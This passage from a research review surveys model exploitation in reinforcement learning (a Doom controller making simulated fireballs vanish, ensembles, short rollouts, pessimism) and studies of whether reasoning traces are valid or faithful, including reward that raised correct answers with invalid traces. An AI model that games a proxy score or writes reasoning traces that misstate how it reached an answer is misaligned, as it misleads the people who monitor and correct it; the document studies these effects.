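I2A, the managers and Thinker's policy all learn from reward in the real task. If an imagined success leads to a bad move, the agent receives less reward, and training changes what it imagines or how it uses the predictions. Chung and colleagues argue that this prevents an agent from exploiting errors in its model, a danger for methods that maximise imagined reward. I2A's success with a faulty world model supports the argument, but Chung and colleagues did not test Thinker with a deliberately bad one. Real reward corrects only the mistakes that affect results during training, so an agent may still rely on false predictions in unfamiliar situations.

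Agents trained on real reward also don't always learn how much to trust value estimates. Chung and colleagues trained a version of Thinker with K = 1, which received value estimates but never imagined anything. It did worse than the same algorithm in the ordinary game. They suspect that it relied too heavily on the estimates and neglected to learn from the screen. When they hid the summary containing these estimates at random 20% of the time, performance recovered.

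Outcome reward gives a reasoning model some of the same protection. It can teach the model to abandon an unpromising approach or give less weight to an uncertain step, but false steps that don't harm the outcome can remain.

### Where the result of a thought comes from

When Thinker considers a push, its policy chooses the push and its world model predicts the resulting screen. In a chain of thought, the same policy writes both "23 − 20 =" and "3". Both are augmented decision processes whose thought actions need no reward of their own, but they produce the next thought state differently. Thinker's world model adds a prediction that may be wrong. The program running a language model appends the token the policy chose, a step that can't go wrong but adds nothing else.

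| | Thinker | Chain of thought under outcome reward |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy chooses | A move to imagine and whether to reset | The next token |
| What supplies the result | A separate world model | The same policy, in later tokens |
| What trains the result | Comparison with real play | Pretraining, then reward for the answer |
| How to abandon a line of thought | Reset to the real position | Write something else after it |
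| Number of thoughts | 19 before each move | Chosen by the policy, up to a limit |

This difference affects what reward can distort. Reward can teach Thinker's policy to imagine other moves, but it can't directly train the world model to show a box passing through a wall. In a language model, outcome reward changes the weights that produce both the question and the result, so it can train the model to produce false results.

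The DRC network is closer to a language model in this respect, since one network both writes and reads its internal state and reward trains all of it. Its plans still corresponded to what the agent later did. Thoughts can therefore carry useful information without a separate predictor, but the predictor made Thinker's thoughts much easier to inspect. Reading the DRC's plans required probes and a guess about what to look for.

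Steps in which a language model gets results from a separate source, such as a program or a web search, are not thought actions. Thinker is a borderline case because Chung and colleagues treat the world model as a tool external to the agent. Its imaginary steps count as thought actions only if the world model counts as part of the agent.

### Limits of evidence from puzzles

Predictions in Sokoban are unusually easy to check. The rules are deterministic, the whole board is visible, and the agent can test every imagined push by making the move. A step in a mathematical proof is also either right or wrong, but no later observation shows which. A sentence that weighs two considerations may have no agreed standard of correctness. The success of Thinker's separate predictor therefore doesn't establish that one could train a similar predictor for reasoning in general.

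The agents also learned without pretraining on text. Bush and colleagues compare the way the DRC revises its plans with the way DeepSeek-R1 corrects itself. The behaviour is similar, but the DRC had to learn it through reward, while DeepSeek-R1 could build on examples from its pretraining text. Experiments on the DRC therefore can't show how much of a language model's self-correction comes from reward and how much comes from pretraining.

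Thinker also chooses among only five moves in Sokoban and takes 19 imaginary steps before each real one, while a long chain-of-thought trace has thousands of tokens. Its success without a planning reward is therefore weak evidence that a final reward can train each step of a long trace.

Finally, these agents could not explain their actions. An imagined screen can show a box in the wrong place, but it can't give a false reason for moving the box. Accurate screens are therefore no evidence of whether a language model's trace would reveal a motive that its developers might penalise.

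## Experiments in which planners exploit errors in their own models

Thinker's policy learned from reward in the real game, so it gained little from relying on a false prediction. Many other planners use only their world model's scores to choose a plan or train a policy. When those scores contain errors, searching for the highest score partly selects for plans that the model overrates. Researchers call this model exploitation.

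### The optimizer's curse

An agent has ten plans, all worth 0. Its world model scores each one with random noise of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so every score is right on average. But the agent picks the plan with the highest score, and the highest of ten scores averages about 1.5. With a hundred plans it averages about 2.5, and with a thousand about 3.2. The chosen plan is still worth 0, so searching through more plans only makes the agent overestimate its choice by more.

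Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* and proposed a Bayesian correction, which pulls each score towards the value expected before seeing it. If the plans' true values, like the errors, have a standard deviation of 1, half of the variance in the scores is noise, and the agent should halve every score. The best of a hundred plans then scores about 3.5 and has a true value of about 1.8. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, because a plan that is far better than the rest doesn't need a lucky error to win. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this pattern when they corrected an error in their simulation.

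In these examples the agent still makes the best choice it can, and only its expectations are wrong. The choice itself gets worse when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose ten familiar plans are worth 1 and have exact scores, while a hundred unfamiliar plans are worth 0 and have noisy scores. The highest score among the unfamiliar plans will be about 2.5, so the agent will almost certainly choose a plan worth 0.

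### Errors that build up along a rollout

Compounding error is a separate problem that arises even when the planner considers only one plan. A world model predicts the second step from its own prediction of the first, so an early mistake affects every later prediction. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and the model never recovers from a mistake, a 10-step rollout is fully correct about 90% of the time, and a 100-step rollout only about 37% of the time. These errors can make a plan look better or worse than it is.

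Longer rollouts also worsen the optimizer's curse. If each step adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2 to a plan's score, the total error has a standard deviation of 1 after 25 steps and 2 after 100. The highest-scoring of a hundred plans with a true value of zero would then score about 2.5 after 25 steps and 5 after 100.

### A simulated game without fireballs

The best-known demonstration is in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). The agent plays a task based on the video game Doom, in which it has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and used them to train a world model to predict a compressed version of the next frame and whether the agent would die. They then trained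 a controller with only 1,088 parameters entirely inside the world model's simulation of the game.

In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that, in some games, kept the simulated monsters from shooting at all. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving, which is impossible in the real game. The world model was unreliable in situations unlike its training data. The controller could also read the world model's hidden state, which made such tricks easier to find.

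To make them harder to find, Ha and Schmidhuber raised the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the world model samples the next frame. They tested each resulting controller in 100 real games:

| Temperature in training | Score in the simulated game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
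| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers were nearly perfect in simulation and slightly worse than random play in the real environment. The first row is weaker evidence of exploitation than the vanishing fireballs, an error that the controller triggered by its own movements. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so almost any policy would have had a near-perfect score and training had little basis for preferring one policy over another.

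Noise makes the agent less likely to learn tricks that exploit the world model's errors. A trick that depends on one exact response from the model fails more often when the response varies, so its average score falls. Noise doesn't make the model's predictions more accurate, so errors still compound. Too much noise also makes the simulated game too hard to learn from, which fits the lower score in the real game at 1.30.

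### Training against several world models

Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, observed model exploitation during training. They trained simulated robots to swim, hop and run by repeatedly collecting real data with the current policy, fitting a world model to it, and improving the policy inside the model. With a single world model, the swimming robot's predicted performance had risen by the end of a round of policy training, but its real performance had fallen.

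The usual safeguards against overfitting did not solve this. Testing a world model on held-out data shows whether it is accurate in situations like those in the data, but policy training steers the robot towards unfamiliar plans, where data is scarce and the scores are noisy.

Kurutach and colleagues therefore trained several networks on the same data, each with different starting weights and a different order of examples. At each imagined step, the program picked one network at random to make the prediction. Policy training continued only while the policy kept improving in at least 70% of the networks. Performance rose as the number of networks increased from 1 to 5, 10 and 20, most clearly on the robots that were harder to control. The full method matched the performance of algorithms without a world model while using about a hundredth of the real data.

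An ensemble reduces the error caused by selection, because an error that inflates a plan's score in one network is unlikely to appear in all of them. If each of the hundred worthless plans got the average score of five networks with independent errors, the best would score about 1.1 instead of 2.5. But networks trained on the same data tend to share errors. If half of the error variance is shared, the best plan scores about 1.9, and adding networks cannot bring it below about 1.8. Compounding error also remains, since each network still builds on earlier predictions.

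### Short rollouts from real situations

A more direct remedy for compounding error is to imagine fewer steps. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) introduced a method called MBPO in *When to Trust Your Model*. It starts each imagined rollout from a situation the agent has actually visited, continues for only k steps, and trains the policy on many such rollouts.

They also derived a limit on how far a policy's real return can fall below its predicted one. For full-length rollouts, the limit multiplies the model's error per step by a factor that grows with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99. For k-step rollouts from real situations, the corresponding factor grows with k/(1 − γ), which is 100 for a single step at the same γ. Their first version of this limit was smallest at k = 0, which means not using the world model at all. It assumed the model's error grows quickly as the policy moves away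 from the one that collected the data. They measured slower growth, especially with more data, and a revised limit justified short rollouts.

In experiments with a simulated hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, although single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were fairly accurate but led to worse policies, and at 500 steps the predictions were too poor for effective learning. The predicted and real returns of the trained policy agreed closely, and in the other tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return, whereas exploitation would lead to overestimates. MBPO also uses an ensemble, though, so these results can't be attributed to short rollouts alone.

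Shortening rollouts limits compounding error, which keeps the errors in the scores small and leaves the planner less to exploit. It can also make an agent short-sighted. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that, at the extreme, a policy optimized only on the starting situations does not take the future into account. MBPO avoids this by learning a value function to estimate the rewards after the rollout ends, but that estimate can also be wrong.

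### Pessimism and fresh data

A planner can also lower the scores that are likely to be unreliable. In the earlier example, after subtracting 2 from each noisy score, the best unfamiliar plan scores about 0.5 on average, and the agent chooses a familiar plan worth 1 about 87% of the time. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) describes two versions of this idea. Robust methods judge each policy by its worst result across a range of plausible world models. MOReL, a method from 2020, sends an imagined rollout into a state it can't leave whenever the model's prediction of the next step is too uncertain.

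Pessimism mainly addresses the planner's tendency to select plans that its model overrates, although MOReL also cuts off rollouts where errors would start to accumulate. Pessimism relies on an estimate of where the model is unreliable, so it does not penalize errors the model makes with high confidence. It can also rule out plans that are unfamiliar but good. Some older algorithms instead send the agent towards uncertain situations to collect data that would resolve the uncertainty.

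New real data reduces both errors, but only in the situations the agent visits. The next round of optimization can find other errors, so the agent has to keep collecting data. It may even need to fail in order to collect the right data. Kurutach and colleagues tried using real performance to decide when to stop each round of policy training, which should have prevented the policy from exploiting the model's errors. This worked less well than the ensemble, because the cautious policy explored too little and the world model learned less.

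### Exploitation in large world models

Recent world models are far larger and generate realistic video, but robots trained in them still exploit their errors. Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, trained a humanoid robot to lift a box using a world model with 1.4 billion parameters. To find the model's faults, they used reinforcement learning to produce policies with artificially high scores in the world model or the learned reward model. They then ran those policies on the real robot and trained the world model further on the recordings. Seven rounds of this supplied 4.4 of the 20.9 hours of training data. The need for so many rounds suggests that repairing some errors left others to exploit.

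*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds a simulator for robot arms from a video model with about 5 billion parameters. In one example, the simulator generated a successful grasp from actions that failed in reality. Training on such videos rewards the actions that failed. *WoVR* starts some rollouts near the moments where the current policy fails, so the simulator has fewer steps to predict in a row. It later updates the simulator with data from the improved policy.

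WoVR was tested on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, with 2,500 recorded attempts per group of tasks for every method. It raised the average success rate of a policy trained on very few demonstrations from 40.5% to 69.5%, while WMPO, an earlier method that also trains inside a video model, reached 50.9%. On the longest tasks, WoVR raised success from 13.8% to 35.8%, and WMPO brought no improvement. On a real Franka arm, WoVR raised success from 51.1% to 80.0%. WoVR's video model was also larger and more accurate than WMPO's, so the comparison doesn't show how much the safeguards contributed.

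Some errors in these models are systematic. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) finds that current video models are poor at simulating failures caused by small mistakes in a robot's actions. If the model shows a near miss as a success, the score is too high even before the optimizer selects anything. An ensemble won't help if every model in it has the same bias. The paper's remedy is to collect near-successes as training data and train the world model to predict success or failure along with the video.

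### A limit on safe planning

Better world models reduce these errors, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that small ones are enough for some exploitation to be possible. It calls a world model exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_real(π) > J_real(π′) but J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

where J is a policy's expected return in the real environment or in the model. If the agent can vary its action probabilities continuously, such a pair always exists unless the model ranks every policy correctly or gives all of them the same value. This remains true when the agent considers only nearly optimal policies. The four-rooms model that predicted impossible diagonal moves is an exception, because it is proper value equivalent for every policy.

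The difference between the two policies may be negligible, so the paper also asks how far ahead an agent can plan before a larger reversal becomes possible. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states after any action. No two policies can be in opposite orders by more than ε in both the model and reality if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

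H = ½ · [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

For ε = 1 and an error of 1%, the horizon H is 11, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91. Planning with γ = 0.99 requires an error of about 0.01%, so reducing the error a hundredfold lengthens the horizon only about ninefold. The formula gives the worst case over all environments with finitely many states and actions, and many real tasks may tolerate larger errors.

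### What exploitation requires

The theorem establishes that misranked policies exist, but exploitation also requires an optimizer that finds them. A world model can be badly wrong about a single fixed plan, but this isn't exploitation because the error played no part in choosing the plan. The more plans an optimizer compares, or the longer it trains a policy, the more likely it is to find one that the model scores too highly.

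The optimizer must also be working on a proxy, a score that can differ from the real result. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller had such a proxy because its reward came from the simulation, whereas I2A's reward came from the real game. A language model's judgement of its own answer is also a proxy if training or selection favours the answers the model approves.

Finally, a planner can exploit a model's errors only if it can reach them and they favour some plans over others. An error that raises every plan's score equally doesn't change which plan is chosen, and an error about a situation that no available plan leads to does no harm. In MuZero, the policy network keeps the search near familiar moves, so many of the model's errors stay out of reach. Stronger optimization can reach those errors even if the model hasn't changed.

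## Small transformers whose reasoning can be checked step by step

Under outcome reward, a trace with false steps scores the same as a correct one if both reach the right answer. Measuring how often this happens requires checking every step, and no program can do that reliably for ordinary prose. Some researchers have therefore trained small transformers from scratch on synthetic problems with a fixed notation, so that a program can verify each line.

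Each training example consists of a problem, a trace and an answer, and the model learns to predict the next token. Researchers can replace the traces with faulty or irrelevant ones, without changing the problems or answers, and measure how much the model's accuracy falls.

### Search traces for mazes

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, used mazes on a grid of 30 × 30 squares. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of squares it has reached but not yet explored. At each step it explores the square on the list with the lowest

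f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A square that is 3 steps from the start, and 4 columns and 2 rows from the goal, has f = 3 + 6 = 9. The trace has one entry for each square the algorithm adds to the list and another for each square it explores and closes.

A checking program replays the trace. It rejects a trace that enters a wall, closes a square that was not on the list, or implies a different path from the model's answer.

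The models had about 380 million parameters and started from random weights. One was trained on 500,000 mazes without loops, generated with Wilson's algorithm. It found a correct path in 79.9% of new mazes of this kind, and 97.7% of those paths came with a valid trace. Another model was trained on 500,000 grids with randomly scattered walls. It solved 56.2% of new grids of this kind, and 81.1% of those solutions came with a valid trace.

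The link between correct paths and valid traces was weaker for longer searches. Another model, trained on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, solved 67.8% of new mazes within that range, and 87.9% of its correct paths had valid traces. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved 16.2%, and only 51.8% of its correct paths had valid traces.

### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues then gave each training maze the trace of a different maze, but kept the correct path as its answer. The table shows the percentage of test mazes that each model solved:

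| Training mazes | Training traces | Wilson mazes | Depth-first mazes | Random-walk caves | Scattered walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Scattered walls | Correct | 40.8 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Scattered walls | Swapped | 45.8 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The models with swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they did about as well as the models with correct traces, and much better on some mazes. A second training run with scattered walls gave the same ordering. As the share of swapped traces rose toward 100%, accuracy dipped and then recovered. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the traces' consistency matters more than their correctness.

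It is less clear why irrelevant traces did better than correct ones. One possible reason is that mistakes in a trace hurt a model that relies on it, but not one that has learned to ignore it. Over the five sets of test mazes, 31% of the traces from the scattered-walls model with correct training traces had a malformed entry as their first error, compared with 4% for its swapped counterpart. Many traces also ran to the limit of 32,000 tokens without reaching an answer.

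### What reward did to the search traces

Imitation had taught these models to write traces. Valmeekam and colleagues then trained them further with GRPO, rewarding correct paths.

For the Wilson model with correct traces, accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6% and trace validity stayed near 98%. For the scattered-walls model, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Reward mostly added correct paths with invalid traces, which rose from about 11% to 50% of all test mazes, while correct paths with valid traces fell only from about 46% to 39%.

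The models trained on both correct and swapped traces provide a more direct test because they could write either kind. When three-quarters of the training traces were swapped, the share of correct paths that had valid traces fell from 30.3% to 13.2% during GRPO, while accuracy rose from 60.0% to 91.2%. When one-quarter were swapped, that share rose from 84.9% to 91.9%. Reward seems to have strengthened whichever kind of trace already worked better for each model. One would expect this if only the consequences of a trace matter in training, as with value-equivalent world models.

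### A word problem with a known solution

Puduppully and colleagues repeated the swap with school mathematics, where a trace is a derivation instead of a record of a search. They used iGSM, a program that generates word problems together with a complete map of which quantities depend on which. The manatee problem from the beginning comes from this benchmark. In full, it states that:

- each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine);
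- each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea;
- each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees;
- each estuary has 2 walruses.

The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The reference trace starts with 3 + 18 = 21 manatees, and therefore 21 glands per manatee. Each manatee then has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which becomes 16, and the marsh has 21 × 16 = 336 organs, which becomes 14. The solver has to work out that it needs the number of organs per manatee, which does not appear in the problem, and that it can ignore the walruses.

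The checker accepts a trace only if it passes four checks:

1. Every symbol has a definition earlier in the trace.
2. Each step uses exactly the quantities that the problem prescribes.
3. The arithmetic is right.
4. The last step defines the quantity in the question.

The checker does not test how a step combines its quantities, so a trace can pass and still lead to a wrong answer. One model used all the right quantities in its last step but multiplied the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard.

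Puduppully and colleagues trained models with 12 layers and 124 million parameters on problems with up to 15 operations. They then tested the models on problems with up to 23 operations, using 4,096 problems at each of several operation counts.

### Right answers after wrong steps

The "clean" model saw only valid traces, with no unnecessary steps. It solved nearly all problems of the length it had trained on, and its accuracy fell to 58% on the longest. The last two columns below follow from the published counts:

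| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Invalid traces among all outputs | Invalid traces that led to the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 1% | 41% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 20% | 32% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 12.5% | 29% | 33% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 21.4% | 43% | 34% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 58% | 32% |

At 23 operations, nearly a third of the correct answers followed an invalid trace. Puduppully and colleagues describe this as answer correctness separating from trace validity on unfamiliar problems. But from 20 operations on, an invalid trace led to the right answer about a third of the time at every level, and the main change was that the model wrote many more invalid traces. Even on the longest problems, a valid trace led to the right answer 94% of the time, so validity was still a good predictor of a right answer.

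A third of wrong derivations still reach the correct answer, which is a high rate, and the benchmark helps to explain it. Of the 750 invalid traces with correct answers at 23 operations, 377 used a wrong quantity in some step. In 234 of these, the wrong quantity happened to have the same value as the right one, and in 119 the trace later multiplied the error by zero. Both accidents are common when there are only 23 possible values. Fewer errors would lead to correct answers in problems with a wider range of numbers, as in the earlier estimate for AIME answers.

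Another 352 of the 750 did not parse, for instance because they used an undefined symbol. None contained an arithmetic error. Slightly more than half of the 750 passed every check that does not require referring back to the problem.

The exact percentages depend on the training run. Two runs of the same recipe differed by ten points in accuracy at 23 operations, although 68% of correct answers had valid traces in both. iGSM's creators reported correct answers with valid traces on 76.8% of these problems, compared with 39.7% here. A better-trained model might therefore write far fewer invalid traces, although doubling the training length raised the 39.7% only to 41.3%.

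### Swapped and shuffled derivations

Other models learned from traces that belonged to different problems, or from traces whose opening sentences had been reduced to a jumble of their own tokens. None of them ever wrote a trace that passed the checks. Their accuracy, in percent, was:

| Training traces | 5 operations | 10 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
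| Clean | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 100.0 | 99.5 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% shuffled | 100.0 | 95.4 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% shuffled | 97.2 | 90.7 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| Swapped | 96.5 | 36.6 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 98.2 | 58.2 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Over the whole training range, the model with swapped traces answered 82% of problems correctly, even though its traces did not match the questions. A model that wrote no trace answered 88%. These averages are high because most of the problems were short enough to solve within the network's layers. On problems with 20 or more operations, both models did little better than one that always answers 0, which would be right about 15% of the time.

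Shuffling the first 10% of sentences barely hurt performance. Because the shuffling always covered whole sentences, it affected about 21% of the tokens, but the rest of the trace stayed intact and the shuffled block still contained the right numbers. In one example from the model with 30% shuffled, the block included the symbols B and K and the values 13 and 22 among scraps of shop names. The later, well-formed steps correctly used B = 13 and K = 22. In another example, the model took a 5 from the block when it needed a 19, and the error carried through to the answer. A person can't read these blocks, but the model evidently used them as a workspace.

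Puduppully and colleagues also tested an inference by iGSM's creators that models trained on it plan, since they write only the steps a question needs. The training traces also contained only those steps. When a model instead learned from traces that computed every quantity in the problem, the share of its traces without unnecessary steps fell from 99.9% to 40.2% at 15 operations.

They then asked the clean model about a different quantity in the same problem. In the manatee problem, for example, the new question could ask for the number of salivary glands instead of the number of organs in the marsh. The model usually left out unnecessary steps, but any it added mostly belonged to the original question. At 20 operations, the share of correctly answered problems with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in problems with more irrelevant sentences. A concise trace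 is therefore weak evidence that the model chose its steps by planning.

### Does the content of a trace matter?

The iGSM results are strong evidence against the general claim that extra tokens help whatever they contain, though the maze results seem to support it. In iGSM, irrelevant derivations were worse than none for most problem lengths, and only relevant ones let the model solve problems well beyond what its layers could handle.

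Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the problems get harder. The unfamiliar mazes had a different structure on a grid of the same size, while the harder word problems needed more steps in sequence. This explanation fits the theoretical limits on how much a transformer can compute per token. It also fits an earlier experiment they cite, in which meaningless filler tokens did nearly as well as reasoning on a task that a network can solve in parallel, but did not replace reasoning that has to proceed step by step.

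The explanation doesn't account for every result. On Wilson mazes, swapped traces raised accuracy from 10% to 83%, while on familiar iGSM problems they lowered it slightly. One clue comes from a smaller test in which Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, on 50,000 mazes with traces in plain English. It solved 99.7% of Wilson mazes without traces and 98.0% with swapped ones. On depth-first mazes it solved 78.2% without traces, 76.6% with swapped traces and 99.3% with correct ones. They regard these results as broadly consistent with their main finding, but here swapped traces were no better than none. Perhaps swapped traces had helped the networks that weren't pretrained to learn about grids, which a pretrained model may already have known about. Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen may have seen maze problems before.

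*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) supports the view that some of the content of a trace matters a great deal. In its experiments, changing an intermediate value in a trace changed the final output, much as changing a variable changes the result of a program. Removing the tokens that do not hold intermediate results did not reduce performance. The model may therefore rely mostly on the numbers in such traces, while the words around them matter mainly to human readers.

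Puduppully and colleagues claim that a trace can help a model without being a valid derivation, and that its reliability on familiar problems may not carry over to harder ones. They explicitly decline to conclude that chain of thought does not matter.

### Whether to call these tokens thoughts

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly, in the position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, against describing intermediate tokens as if they were human thoughts. Kambhampati, of Arizona State University, also took part in both experimental studies, so the position paper and much of its evidence come from the same group.

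They argue against the belief that a user can read a trace as an account of how the model reached its answer. They argue that researchers see "aha" or "wait" in a trace and assume that the model has had a human-like insight. But writing "aha" changes the model's next step only by adding one token to its input. This argument is not decisive, because the detection of an error could still have made "aha" probable at that point.

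Kambhampati and colleagues worry that traces give people false trust in a model's answers. In one study they describe, showing people a trace or a summary of it made them more likely to accept the answer, right or wrong. In another, DeepSeek-R1's long traces worked best for training a smaller model, but participants rated them the least interpretable. They therefore recommend checking the answers themselves and letting traces take whatever form helps the model.

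As an alternative account, they propose that a trace works as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, some text PA may make the model more likely to succeed:

P(success | T + PA) > P(success | T)

Training teaches the model to produce a suitable PA for each task, but the inequality doesn't require PA to mean anything to a person. A correct partial sum satisfies the inequality, and a string of dots might too. The account is therefore hard to refute, but it doesn't predict which additions will help. For example, it would not have predicted that swapped traces help with mazes but fail on long word problems.

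The paper's conclusion is more moderate than its title. It allows that traces can have an interpretable meaning, but argues that they don't have to. Its argument also doesn't cover tool calls, which have to make sense to something outside the model, or research into how the tokens help the model itself. The objection mostly doesn't apply to Hanna and Corrado's definition of thinking, because a letter in a grid world can count as a thought without describing anything.

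*State over Tokens* (2025) takes a position between the two sides. It distinguishes reasoning tokens, which carry the state of a computation from one step to the next, from reasoning text, which is how a reader understands the same tokens in English. The shuffled iGSM traces illustrate the distinction because they carried state but made no sense as text. In the blog post *On Anthropomorphizing Token Traces*, a researcher agrees with much of the position paper but goes further, doubting that anyone will be able to look inside language models' cognitive processes at all.

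In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disputes how far such studies apply to current systems. He maintains that the company's model reasons as a human would, and he cites the published reasoning behind a mathematical proof as evidence. The magazine notes, however, that OpenAI had released a rewritten summary, not the raw trace. Bubeck also dismisses a set of critical results from Apple, which he attributes to a training quirk in obsolete models. That reply concerns what models can solve and leaves open whether their traces describe how they solve it. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told the magazine he doubted that reinforcement learning encourages models to produce faithful traces.

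### What training by imitation leaves out

A model trained on swapped traces writes irrelevant text because its training data contained it. Its results show that a network can answer correctly after writing such text, but not that a model rewarded for correct answers would learn to write it. The GRPO stage of the maze study comes closer to testing that, although its models had already learned their traces by imitation.

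The effect of reward may also depend on the kind of error. The maze study swapped whole traces, and reward left them as invalid as before. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) instead corrupts single equations and carries the error forward, and it concludes that reinforcement learning unlearns the corrupted reasoning. It uses 361 versions of the imitation data, varying the correctness of the trace and of the answer separately.

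The lack of language pretraining also matters. A network with random weights has learned nothing that would make a trace about the wrong maze less likely than a trace about the right one. A pretrained model has already learned patterns in text, and flawed traces can be useful to it for other reasons. *Shape of Thought* (2025) finds that fine-tuning on a stronger model's traces can improve mathematical reasoning more than fine-tuning on correct human-written solutions, even when the traces end in wrong answers. It attributes this partly to how closely the traces resemble what the model being trained would already write.

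Finally, the checkers test whether a trace is valid, but they can't show whether it is faithful, meaning that it records the computation that produced the answer. They also count an otherwise correct trace as invalid if a single symbol is wrong, though a person monitoring the model might still learn a good deal from the rest of it.

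## Language agents trained to predict consequences in their reasoning

Checking the traces in mazes and word problems required a specially designed notation. When an agent plays a game or works on a computer, it can write what it expects an action to do before taking it, and researchers can then compare the prediction with what happens. Several groups have trained language models to write such predictions, so their traces contain imagined rollouts in words.

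Suppose an agent writes that clicking "Save" will close a window, and then clicks. The prediction is a thought action, and the click is an environment action. If an error message appears instead, training can correct the prediction immediately, as it could with the cart's world model, whereas a false step in a mathematics trace gets no such correction.

Language models can learn to predict the consequences of actions very accurately. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys text world models, which take a state and an action and predict the next state as text. It cites single-step accuracy of about 99% in structured environments such as ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. Those models learned from recorded actions and their results. It is less clear whether an agent rewarded only for completing tasks learns to predict accurately.

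### Three ways to train predictions

In *Dyna-Think*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, both to predict and to act. They used GPT-4o to shorten DeepSeek-R1's traces on computer tasks to the reasoning, the chosen action and the predictions about that action. Imitating the shortened traces raised average success from 14.2% to 22.6% on 174 tasks based on OSWorld, a benchmark of work in desktop programs. Imitating the full traces gave 20.9% and took about twice as many tokens. Yu and colleagues conclude that predictions are the central part of R1's reasoning, but the shortened traces also kept other reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the predictions.

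The model then attempted the training tasks, which produced 116 recorded runs, 35 of them successful. Yu and colleagues used all 116 to compare three training objectives:

- **Next state:** the model predicts the text description of the next screen.
- **State change:** the model predicts only what the action changed.
- **Critique:** GPT-4o compares the prediction in the trace with the next screen and writes a comment, and the model learns to write that comment as part of its trace.

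In one example, the trace includes a plan to copy a file into a folder called dir1, and the critique suggests first making sure that dir1 exists.

Each version then learned to imitate the 35 successful runs. The baseline learned only from those runs. Another comparison followed the older Dyna method, in which a second language model simulates the computer and supplies extra practice runs. The table gives average success in percent:

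| Prediction training | OSWorld, all tasks | OSWorld, programs not used in training | WindowsAgentArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 16.3 | 28.4 |
| Separate simulator | 24.1 | 17.6 | 20.9 |
| Next state | 25.9 | 19.0 | 34.9 |
| State change | 23.2 | 12.4 | – |
| Critique | 26.6 | 17.6 | 32.8 |

WindowsAgentArena tests similar skills on Windows, which none of these models had trained on. The difference between next-state and critique training on OSWorld is smaller than the variation between evaluation runs. The next-state gain is easier to interpret because its targets came directly from recorded screens, whereas critique training also transferred knowledge from GPT-4o. Predicting only the change did not help, although it seems well suited to this kind of task. A web page can run to thousands of tokens, while a typical action changes only a few elements, as the survey by Li and colleagues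 notes.

Yu and colleagues collected 703 more runs for critique training, without checking whether the agent had succeeded. The agent then solved more tasks at least once in three attempts, but it did not become much more consistent. Better predictions may help an agent find a solution without making it choose that solution every time.

### Traces built from real outcomes

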